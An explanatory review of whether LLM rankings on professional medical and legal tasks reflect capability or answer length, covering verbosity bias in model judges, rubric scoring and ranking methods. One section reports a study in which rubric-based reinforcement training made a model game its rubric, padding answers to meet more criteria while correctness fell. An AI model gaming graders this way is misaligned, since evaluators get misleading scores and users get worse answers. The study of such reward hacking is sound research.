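# Do rankings of language models on professional tasks measure capability or answer length?

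## What do these benchmarks rank, and where can answer length enter the score?

A benchmark for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Older benchmarks of medical and legal knowledge consisted mostly of multiple-choice exams, which a computer can mark against an answer key. These exams have largely become too easy for models. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) puts their accuracy on MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, at about 99%. Researchers have since turned to tasks closer to professional work, such as advising on a patient, drafting a legal memo, turning a stack of military documents into a planning brief, or condensing a hospital record. Judges score the models' answers, and the benchmark's makers publish a ranking of the models by score.

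Longer answers tend to score higher on professional tasks, and models differ widely in how much they write. In *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had models write reports on problems in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Average report length ranged from 1,784 to 24,167 characters across models. A high ranking may therefore reflect what a model knows, how much it writes, or both.

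### Why there is no answer key

Two good pieces of professional work can look quite different. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of military planning, notes that two briefs can both be sound but differ in wording, organization and emphasis. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade legal answers, notes that no answer key can list every acceptable text, and that German law examiners are not allowed to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong. Examiners also disagree widely about grades. When 15 or 16 of them marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam, a script's highest and lowest grades were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale that ends at 18.

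Summaries can be checked against the record, but someone still has to decide which parts of the record matter. For *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently reviewed 250 possible omissions from 25 model-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered 141 of them clinically meaningful, but both did so for only 71.

A judge replaces the answer key. The judge is a person or, more often, a language model that scores or compares the answers. Models are preferred largely because they cost less. In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues asked experts to compare work products from their own occupations, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. A much cheaper model, trained to imitate the experts, agreed with them 66% of the time.

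### One question, scored three ways

Suppose a man who takes lisinopril and hydrochlorothiazide, two common blood pressure medicines, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. One model answers in 80 words. It advises against ibuprofen, explains that the combination can injure the kidneys, suggests acetaminophen, and tells him to call a doctor if he starts passing much less urine. Another model's 240-word answer gives the same advice and adds that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that existing kidney disease increases the danger. The rest of that answer restates the question and makes general remarks about knees.

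The example is invented, but the lengths are realistic. In *WHBench*, a women's health benchmark (Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar, 2026), the reference answers written by clinicians averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500.

In a **pairwise preference** benchmark, the judge sees both answers, without the models' names, and picks the better one. Here the longer answer makes every point in the shorter one and two more, so length affects the vote through content, which is fair if the patient needs those points. Length can also affect the vote through appearance, because three tidy paragraphs look thorough. A judge may choose them even when the extra words add nothing useful, which researchers call verbosity bias. An impatient judge may instead prefer the shorter answer. The vote does not record why the judge chose an answer.

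It also doesn't record how much better the winner was. If the 240-word style is very slightly preferable on every question and the judge always notices, the model that uses it wins every comparison.

Judges look for qualities that longer answers can supply, such as detail and completeness. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians put their own questions to two models at a time. In the 153 votes that came with a written reason, clinicians cited depth and detail about a third of the time and accuracy about a fifth of the time. In *WorkFactory* (2026), the instructions for model judges comparing professional submissions list completeness right after correctness.

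**An overall grade.** The judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a single score or separate scores for different qualities. In MedHELM, three language models grade open-ended answers from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity. Length can most obviously raise the completeness score, and how much it does so depends on the wording of the scale. *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical benchmark, gives a 5 to any answer with all the essential information, even if it leaves out details that the question does not require, and a 4 to an answer with minor omissions. The 80-word answer therefore gets a 5 from a judge who thinks the blood pressure point is unnecessary and a 4 from one who does not. Length may also lower the clarity score, because the remarks about knees get in the reader's way.

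Some benchmarks explicitly penalize length. *Robust Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations* (2026) reports on a contest in which a model judge graded coverage, the share of the required points that a summary contains, separately from conciseness. In one track, TalTech's system scored 4.49 for coverage and 4.16 for conciseness, while a rival scored 4.37 on both. TalTech's system ranks above the rival on coverage alone but below it when the two grades are averaged.

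**A rubric.** This is a list of criteria, usually written by experts for one task, that an answer meets or fails. Each criterion carries points, and some carry negative points for things a good answer should not contain. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of legal and financial questions, had experts choose weights from −10 to +10. One of their negative criteria applies when an answer discusses a section of the US tax code that has no bearing on the question. The scoring rule in MA-Bench is typical:

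score = (points for positive criteria met − points for wrong moves made) ÷ (all positive points available)

A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer with more mistakes than strengths can score below 0. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | 80 words | 240 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against ibuprofen | +8 | met | met |
| Names kidney injury as the reason | +6 | met | met |
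| Suggests acetaminophen | +5 | met | met |
| Gives a warning sign | +5 | met | met |
| Mentions the effect on blood pressure | +3 | not met | met |
| Mentions existing kidney disease | +3 | not met | met |
| Tells him to stop a prescribed medicine on his own | −8 | absent | absent |
| Score | | 24/30 = 0.80 | 30/30 = 1.00 |

Each additional sentence may meet another criterion, so a model can raise its score by listing every point, even if it cannot tell which ones matter. An additional sentence may also introduce an error. If the longer answer had suggested skipping lisinopril for a few days, it would have scored 22/30, or 0.73, and lost to the shorter one. The padding about knees does not lower the score, because no criterion mentions it. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tests systems that write long research reports, includes negative weights for verbosity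 and irrelevance, but a rubric has such items only if its author thought to write them.

The expert's choice of criteria also affects how much the longer answer gains. If the two 3-point criteria were removed, both answers would score 1.00. The expert's list therefore determined, before any model answered, whether the 160 extra words would earn a fifth of the marks or nothing.

A judge grading pass/fail can still be lenient when a long paragraph only half makes a point. Maurya and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges are lenient towards verbose answers, and they instruct theirs to fail every criterion unless the answer clearly and explicitly meets it.

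### From scores to a ranking

The simplest way to rank models is to average each model's scores over all the tasks, as Akyürek and colleagues do. Other rules can change the order. Bedi and colleagues rank by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins across their 35 component benchmarks. DeepSeek R1 comes first with a win rate of 66%, although o3-mini, which wins 64%, has the higher average score. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of spreadsheet work, counts only the attempts that meet every criterion. Under that rule, the 80-word answer above scores zero and the 240-word answer gets full marks. To discourage answers that include everything, the benchmark also has criteria that forbid anything extra.

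Turning votes between pairs into a ranking takes a further step, because not every model meets every other equally often. The usual method, the Bradley–Terry model, assigns each language model a strength and supposes that one of strength *a* beats one of strength *b* with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)). Equal strengths give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. The fitted strengths are those that make the actual votes most probable. The Elo system, borrowed from chess, instead adjusts the two models' ratings after each vote. In their basic form, both methods give each language model only one number, so any votes it wins because of answer length count toward its strength.

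Whether graders choose between answers or grade each one can matter as much as how the scores are calculated. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) asked clinicians to do both, choosing between two medical answers and grading each from −2 to +2. In 39% of the votes, the chosen answer was graded no higher for accuracy than the rejected one. The chosen answers were also systematically longer. GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the most favourable votes, received failing grades for harmlessness 18.0% of the time, against 7.2% for the runner-up. The models did not all face the same cases, so some of that gap may come from differences between the cases.

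### Which length counts

Output length here means the length of the final answer in characters, words or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Many current models first produce long working, which the judge never sees. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort and found that the length of the working and the length of the final answer can differ greatly.

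| GPT-5 setting | Score | Answer, characters | Tokens produced | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 61.1% | 7,294 | 2,282 | $33.48 |
| High reasoning | 65.9% | 5,451 | 14,583 | $112.34 |

With high effort, the model produced over six times as many tokens but gave a shorter, better answer. Using token counts to measure answer length would make the better answer look like the longer one. Cost is an even worse measure of length because it also depends on the price per token and the amount of input. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, wrote the longest reports for $2.33. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) counts only the characters of the final answer, without the thinking tokens, when it corrects scores for length on the medical benchmarks HealthBench and HealthBench Professional.

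### How far two rankings agree

To test whether length affects a ranking, researchers compare that ranking with a second one, such as the same models ranked after a correction for length or ordered by answer length. The standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation. For *n* models, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *d* is the difference between a model's two positions and the sum is over all models. For four models, this simplifies to 1 − Σ*d*²/10.

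| Model | Original position | Top two swapped | Unrelated order | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Σ*d*² | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| Correlation with original | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Swapping C and D would also give a correlation of 0.8, though the top model would stay the same. The more models there are, the less one swap lowers the correlation. With twenty models, swapping the top two still leaves it above 0.99. A reader who only wants to know which of two models is better can therefore learn little from a high correlation.

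High agreement between judges also does not rule out length bias. In WHBench, two model judges often disagreed about whether a single answer was correct, partly correct or incorrect (their agreement beyond chance was 0.238, where 1 is perfect), yet their rankings of the models correlated at 0.916. Averaging over many answers removed most of the noise, but it would not remove a bias that both judges share. A shared preference for long answers would itself increase their agreement.

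### Two claims that are easy to confuse

There is plenty of evidence that longer answers score higher. People often cite it as if it also showed that length determines how the models rank, which is a separate claim.

Length can produce the order of the models only if they write different amounts and the points gained that way outweigh the gaps between them in everything else. If four models all average 200 words, length cannot be what separates them, even if each one's longer answers score higher than its shorter ones. Sharma and colleagues found correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28 between length and score among reports from the same research system. This pattern within a system does not by itself place one system above another. They acknowledge two possible explanations for it. Fuller reports may simply meet more criteria, or the judge may favour length even when checking one criterion at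 a time. Only an experiment that varies the length and holds the information constant could distinguish between these explanations.

In MedArena, the answers that clinicians preferred had a median of 4,386 characters, against 3,804 for the others, a difference far too large to be due to chance. But when Wu and colleagues added length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, the effect of length was close to zero and the ratings barely changed. Length may still have affected the votes indirectly, since bold type and lists did have an effect and a longer answer has more room for both.

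That leaves three possibilities for what the rankings measure. They may measure length alone, in which case models made to write equal amounts would end up in an unrelated order. They may measure capability alone, with longer answers accompanying higher scores but not causing them. Or a more capable model may write more partly because it has more to say, so that correcting for length also removes some of the capability. In the ibuprofen example, the answer depends on whether the model that wrote 80 words would have mentioned blood pressure if it had written 240, which we can't tell from its score of 0.80.

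## Why do longer answers earn higher scores?

A longer answer can score higher because the judge favors length, because the extra sentences meet more criteria, or because they contain information useful to the reader. These causes usually occur together, as in the 240-word ibuprofen answer. Researchers try to separate them by changing one and keeping the others as constant as they can.

### Padding one answer and cutting another

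*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reports that earlier studies found that GPT-4, when used as a judge, favoured longer answers over shorter ones of comparable quality, sometimes even when the longer answer was wrong. But comparable quality is hard to guarantee when two models write their answers independently.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested whether judges prefer longer answers when the content is the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a brief answer to each of 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that elaborated without adding facts. Five judges compared each pair and could choose either version or declare a tie. A fair judge should declare a tie or lean towards the shorter version. Soumik measures verbosity bias as the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. For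 example, a judge that chooses the longer answer 30 times and the shorter one 10 times, with 10 ties, scores (30 − 10)/50 = +0.40.

A score near zero could mean that the judge recognises filler, or that it ignores content and chooses at random. Soumik therefore added 25 pairs that compare a thorough answer, averaging 485 words, with the same answer cut off at the end of a sentence, averaging 182, so that the longer text is more complete. A judge that assesses content will reject the filler but choose the complete answer, whereas one that uses only length will choose the longer text in both tests.

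| Judge | Verbosity bias, simple prompt | Verbosity bias, detailed prompt | Chose the complete answer over the cut one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

With the simple prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models favoured filler. Claude Sonnet 4 penalised it slightly, scoring −0.12. On 50 pairs, that means it chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one, a gap that chance could easily produce. Llama's +0.44 is a gap of 22 pairs in favour of the longer answer, which chance would very rarely produce. All five judges could recognise a more complete answer, so the three that favoured filler were not judging by length alone.

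The detailed prompt told judges to reason step by step and to grade accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing. Soumik also ran each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. Many benchmark makers would consider this setup more careful, yet all five judges leaned towards the padded answers. Elaboration can make an answer seem more complete and more deeply reasoned, but those two criteria can't fully explain the result, because step-by-step reasoning without the list of criteria had already moved GPT-4o to +0.26.

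The test is flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs, the text meant as the expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored every pair by actual length, but in those 16 the longer text was not a padded copy of the shorter one. Also, elaboration without new facts may not always be filler, since a second explanation may help a reader who missed the first.

### A test that found almost no bias

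Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including all five of Soumik's, and got a very different result. Across 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions with human verdicts, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice. Every correlation was below 0.011. With that many comparisons, chance alone typically shifts a correlation by about 0.02, so none of the 21 is detectably different from zero. Llama 3.3 70B, which favored filler most strongly in Soumik's test, had a correlation of 0.0011.

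The two results may differ partly because real answers usually vary in correctness and relevance as well as length, and those differences can decide the vote. When both answers contain the same facts, even a slight preference for length can decide it. This explanation is incomplete, because a preference that settles close calls should still produce a small positive correlation. Norman and colleagues used one prompt and one measure of bias, and they do not claim that the problem has gone away under other rubrics or on other tasks. Their result is good evidence that length no longer dominates judges' verdicts on ordinary chat questions, but weaker evidence about professional answers of nearly equal merit, where a small bias could decide the winner.

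### Long answers to the wrong question

*The Unreliable Judges* (Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues, 2026), a study of clinical answers, gives clearer evidence of a fault in the judge. It shuffled questions and answers so that each answer was paired with a question it had not been written for. Short answers lost their high scores, as they should have, but long answers kept theirs. No rubric could justify those scores, because a thorough account of knee pain is useless to someone asking about a rash.

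The same researchers also used a technique called steering to alter the judges' internal processing directly. They concluded that verbosity was a major cause of the judges' preference for AI-written answers. The scores given by their 71 human experts were not correlated with length.

### Judges that prefer the shorter answer

Bias can also favor shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which are trained to score answers so that developers can use the scores to train other models. Each reward model chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to grade-school mathematics problems. The researchers created verbose versions by having solutions rewritten at two to three times the length with the same final answer.

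| Reward model | Chose correctly when the correct solution was concise | Chose correctly when the correct solution was verbose |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, did no better than chance unless the correct solution was the verbose one. The other four did worse when the correct solution was verbose. When the researchers removed the models' internal signal for length, DeBERTa's accuracy on verbose correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, so its apparent skill had come entirely from length. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 56.2% to 75.5% when the correct solution was verbose and stayed at about 82% when it was concise, so its bias against length had been hiding some of its ability to distinguish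 correct solutions from incorrect ones.

A mathematics problem has one answer, so a longer solution adds little. Length might affect these models' scores differently for a legal memo. Still, a correction that assumes every automatic judge favors longer answers could add a bias to some judges' scores.

Longer answers also have more room for formatting. Soumik gave the judges pairs with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, bullets and bold type. On the same scale from −1 to +1, the preference for formatting was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, which had not favoured filler. Two human readers chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. A judge that ignores padding can therefore still favour the longer of two real answers because it looks better organised.

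### More sentences, more criteria met

Even a judge with no preference for length will give longer answers more marks if the rubric is mostly a list of things to include. Suppose a model has answered the ibuprofen question and could add one more sentence. The sentence has a 20% chance of meeting a 3-point criterion the answer would otherwise miss, and a 2% chance of triggering the 8-point penalty. On average it adds 0.2 × 3 − 0.02 × 8 = 0.44 points. Leaving it out would score better on average only if the chance of triggering the penalty exceeded 7.5%. These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any rubric in which rewards are common and penalties are rare.

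In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using such rubrics. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the kind that scored well. The model trained on 12,519 medical questions, each with its own rubric, and a judge marked every criterion as met or not met. During training, the average length of its answers grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

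To see what the training had rewarded, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 questions. **Presence criteria** reward an answer for including something, such as three symptoms of a disease or advice to see a doctor. **Absence criteria** reward it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%. The last column below shows how closely meeting each kind of criterion correlated with answer length when the model being trained answered the same question at different stages.

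| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: facts and topics | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% | 0.47 |
| Presence: safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 0.42 |
| Presence: style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.11 |
| Absence: errors and forbidden content | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% | 0.00 |

Across all presence criteria, the correlation with length was 0.525. The largest improvement was in safety advice, which a model can often supply by repeating the same few sentences regardless of the question.

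Mahmoud and colleagues warn that these are correlations. Answers grew longer and met more presence criteria over the same training run, so anything else that changed during the run would show a similar link. The model may also have learned some medicine, or at least learned to use what it already knew. As a next step, the researchers propose moving weight from presence to absence criteria and training the model again, to test whether the rubric's balance causes answers to grow longer.

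The rubric left out much of what makes an answer useful. Three strong judges compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, but factual correctness fell from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80. The longer answers contained more claims, including more false ones, although the proportion of false claims barely changed as the answers met more criteria.

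The preference for the original model also depended on the instructions. Even without the rubric, the judges had instructions to grade conciseness and to rank a short accurate answer above a long one with several errors. They might have scored the longer answers higher without that advice. Still, the comparison shows that the same judges can reverse their verdict on the same answers when the instructions change.

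HealthBench's physician-written rubrics give absence criteria more weight, at 22.5%. On this benchmark, the trained model's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters and its score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, while its overall grade without the rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This milder pattern does not show that more absence criteria would limit answer length, because the model was trained on the other rubrics and only tested on HealthBench.

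Judges also make mistakes when they apply a rubric. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge were rejected by all three stronger judges. That share rose from 39% to 65% over the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. In about a third of all errors, a criterion required two things and the judge gave full credit for one. In about a fifth, the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned the right topic. Longer answers mention more topics, so they probably get more of this undeserved credit, though the researchers did not test that directly.

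### Length carries information

Some of the advantage of longer answers is earned. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that the quality a judge perceives in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers correctness, consistency, freedom from abuse and anything else that makes an answer acceptable regardless of its length. Information mass is the amount of information in an answer that the question does not already determine, measured by conditional entropy. It tends to grow with length. A model wins a comparison when its answer has higher perceived quality than a reference answer.

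Hu and colleagues tested each part separately on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 general instructions. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote the reference answers and judged the comparisons. By definition, its ordinary answers win 50% of the time.

The first experiments varied desirability while keeping information mass about constant. One condition used three copies of GPT-4's answer in a row, which tripled the length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50%. A judge that rewarded length itself would have preferred the tripled answer. The win rate also fell when GPT-4 was told to fill its answers with broad, unrelated details, or to be illogical, inconsistent or offensive.

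They then varied the amount of information in the answers without changing desirability. GPT-4 won 15.96% of comparisons when asked for brief answers limited to the crucial points, and 65.83% when asked for comprehensive ones. Human evaluators also favoured the detailed versions. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate to 70.16% and Llama 3 70B's from 34.32% to 56.50%. With that prompt, Llama 3 beat GPT-4's ordinary answers, although the prompts added no knowledge to either model.

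The formula is an assumption that the experiments support, but its two parts are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A request for comprehensive answers may also make a model reason more carefully, which would raise correctness. Entropy does not distinguish a true statement from a false one, or a useful one from trivia. In one of the paper's examples, the task was only to decide whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 575 words, which added information the question didn't call for, while people chose a much shorter one.

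The harm from favoring more informative answers depends on how often those answers are also better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare two answers about an image. On one benchmark, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges chose correctly more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the pairs so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the first set and 50% on the second.

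### What doubling the length is worth in medical grading

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the combined effect on medical answers. Eight models answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had asked at work, and the same models then judged the answers. Each judge saw all eight answers to a question without the models' names, graded them from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, and ranked them from best to worst.

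The researchers compared answers to the same question rated by the same judge, and controlled for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared in the list, so the estimate does not simply reflect good models that happen to write a lot. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.43) and a rubric score 0.59 points higher. That is a large effect in a list of eight, where the average ranks of the five middle models spanned only 1.25 places, from 3.37 to 4.62.

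The effect was larger in simulated consultations, where each model played a doctor talking to the same patient simulator. Judges ranked the conversations at four points.

| Turns visible to the judge | Improvement in rank when length doubles | Improvement in rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.66 places | 0.68 |
| 4 | 2.83 places | 1.15 |
| 6 | 3.00 places | 1.23 |
| 8 | 2.70 places | 1.15 |

Every conversation had the same number of turns at each point, so the differences in length came from longer turns.

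However, nobody set the length of these answers, so a model's answer may be longer than usual because it contains more useful information, in which case the higher score may be fair. Ansari and colleagues say that the effect may reflect added detail, unnecessary verbosity or both. Three of their five criteria reward sources, checkable specifics and full coverage, all of which make an answer longer. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers, so there was no human benchmark to show how much of the gain was deserved.

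Doubling the length may matter even more when an answer is short. *Guideline-Concordant Answer Quality of Five Large Language Models on Indication Criteria* (2026) examined answers about hip replacement, some of which averaged fewer than 80 words. Each doubling of the word count multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by 16.2 and the odds of a higher comprehensiveness rating by 33.5. Doubling such a short answer can make room for guideline criteria that would otherwise mostly be left out. However, the analysis was exploratory and its margins of error were wide. It also included a counterexample, as GPT-4 used about 20% fewer words than GPT-4o and received similar accuracy ratings.

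### What the judge adds and what the rubric asks for

One way to estimate the judge's share is to give different judges the same answers and criteria. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians and five model judges used 11 criteria to grade answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. The table shows how much the odds of a higher score rose with each standard deviation of extra length, and what a 50% chance would become after that increase.

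| Grader | Odds multiplied by | A 50% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 1.11 | 53% |
| Human clinicians | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.98 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.57 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.38 | 77% |

If longer answers earned higher scores only because they were better, all these graders should have rewarded them about equally. The clinicians' figure is only a rough guide to how much the extra length was worth, because clinicians can also miss things in a long answer. Still, most of the extra credit that Claude and Gemini gave beyond that figure looks like bias. GPT-5 shows that a model judge can avoid this bias, although it graded much more harshly than the clinicians overall.

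Williams and colleagues also traced some of the leniency to the criterion on irrelevant content. Every model judge except GPT-5 was too lenient on it, but there was no such pattern on the criterion for important omissions. A judge with this bias marks down a short answer for what it leaves out but overlooks padding in a long one, so padding may still raise scores even when the rubric explicitly penalises it.

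The rubric's part in rewarding length is easier to see when the same answers receive separate grades for different qualities. In *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns* (2026), length correlated strongly with comprehensiveness (0.84), but only weakly with accuracy (0.26) and safety (0.21). A benchmark that weights comprehensiveness heavily will therefore favour longer answers more than one that grades mainly accuracy and safety, even with the same judge and answers.

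A judge is at fault when it gives credit for filler, for a long answer to the wrong question or for half of a two-part criterion, and a better judge would withhold that credit. But even a perfect judge would give credit for a point the rubric requires, so only a change to the rubric would remove it.

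## Does a link between length and score show that length decides the ranking?

Length and score can be linked at three levels. Longer answers to the same question may score higher than shorter ones. One model's longer answers may score higher than its shorter answers to other questions. Models that write more on average may have higher average scores. Rankings usually order models by their averages, so this third link matters most, but most published correlations describe one of the other two or a mixture of all three.

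### Three levels that can disagree

A link between length and score across questions is weak evidence that length decides the ranking. Suppose a legal benchmark has easy questions that need 800 words and hard ones that need 200. Every model's long answers will then score higher than its short ones, even if the judge ignores length. Since every model answers the same questions, this gives none of them an advantage.

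Pooling every answer from every model can hide a link between length and score as easily as create one. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, length and score were almost uncorrelated across all 800 reports. A positive link on some tasks and a negative one on others could have cancelled out to produce that result, so the researchers also checked each task separately. They found little association between length and score on most tasks.

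A single correlation can also miss a relationship that doesn't follow a straight line. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports overall correlations between length and score of at most 0.15. The lowest-scoring answers averaged only 4.5 to 6.7 words, depending on the model, but answers with the top score of 7 were shorter than those with a 6. GPT-5 wrote two to four times as much as the smaller models trained for these tasks, and the extra text did not bring it higher scores.

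### Longer answers score higher, but longer writers do not

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found a clear disagreement between levels. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort, which produced six answer sheets. Each of the six configurations then graded every sheet three times against a scoring standard from the examination papers, which included an official answer for 16 of the questions.

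On a typical question, longer answers scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was 0.60 to 0.74, depending on the judge. But longer answer sheets did not have higher average scores.

| Answer sheets | Average length | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, three sheets | about 230 characters | 0.875 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, three sheets | about 520 characters | 0.868 |

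Sonnet wrote 2.3 times as much as Luna and scored about the same. The best sheet (0.934) and the worst (0.790) both came from Luna and were nearly the same length, so length cannot explain the gap between their scores. At high effort, Luna's answers averaged 234 characters and scored 0.055 higher than Sonnet's, which averaged 538.

These invented numbers show how longer answers can win on every question without giving the longer writer a higher average.

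| Question | Brief writer, characters | Brief writer, score | Wordy writer, characters | Wordy writer, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer 1 | 130 | 0.90 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Short answer 2 | 160 | 0.90 | 120 | 0.80 |
| Essay | 400 | 0.80 | 1,340 | 1.00 |
| Average | 230 | 0.87 | 520 | 0.87 |

The wordy writer's average length is high only because of its long essay, and the essay is the only question it wins. On the other two questions, it writes slightly less than its rival and loses. Something similar may have happened in Lin's experiment, where essays probably account for much of the difference in average length, but the six writers' essays all scored within 0.04 of one another.

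Statisticians call this kind of disagreement between levels Simpson's paradox. In Lin's explanation, the answer that covers more of the required points on a given question is both longer and better, so length indicates completeness, but not when two writers have different styles.

If every writer answers every question, the within-question link splits exactly into two parts. First subtract the question's average from each length and each score. Then:

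link within questions = link between writers' averages + link between departures from those averages

A link here means a covariance, the average product of a length difference and the matching score difference. The last term is positive when writers score higher than usual on the questions where they write more than usual. In the invented table, the within-question link is 16.25, and all of it comes from the last term because the two writers' average scores are equal.

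Ansari and colleagues found that longer medical answers ranked higher, and the same distinction applies here. They controlled for which model wrote each answer, so their figure describes what happens when a model writes more than it usually does, not which models owe their position to length.

Equal averages do not prove that length had no effect on the scores, however. All the long sheets in Lin's experiment came from Sonnet. If Sonnet's answers were slightly weaker, but the judges made up the difference by rewarding their length, the averages would look the same. One way to test this would be to cut Sonnet's answers to Luna's length without removing any required point, then grade them again.

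The official answers make a bonus for length less likely, because judges who have them can rely less on impressions. On a subset of 12 questions, Lin removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answers, and the judges agreed as well as before. When Lin also removed the official answers, agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628 (1 is perfect) and scores rose by 0.074. Professional tasks usually have no official answer, so a judge of legal memos may reward length even if Lin's judges did not.

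### Habit or knowledge

If models that write more score higher, there are two possible reasons. A model may tend to write more regardless of what it knows, and the extra length may raise its score. Length is then a confounder, something other than capability that differs between the models and affects the result. Or a model may write more because it knows more, which makes length a mediator, a step through which knowledge leads to a higher score.

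The same correction for length is right in the first case but wrong in the second. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted points. Model A scores 0.70 with 700 words, and model B scores 0.60 with 600. An analyst then subtracts 0.10 for every 100 words above 600.

| | A writes more out of habit | A writes more because it knows more |
|---|---|---|
| Points that A knows | 6 | 7 |
| Points that B knows | 6 | 6 |
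| A's extra 100 words | padding that a lenient judge mistakes for a seventh point | the seventh point |
| Raw scores, A and B | 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.70 and 0.60 |
| Corrected scores, A and B | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 and 0.60 |
| Correct verdict | a tie | A is better |

In the last column, correcting for length also removes a real difference in knowledge, which is over-correction. The two columns have the same lengths and scores, so we can't determine which case applies from lengths and scores alone.

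Real models probably combine the two. A simple linear version is:

length = *c* × knowledge + habit

score = *a* × knowledge + *b* × length

Here *c* is how much more a model writes for each additional thing it knows, *b* is what each additional word earns, and *a* is what knowledge earns at a given length, for example by making an answer more accurate. Putting the first line into the second gives:

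score = (*a* + *bc*) × knowledge + *b* × habit

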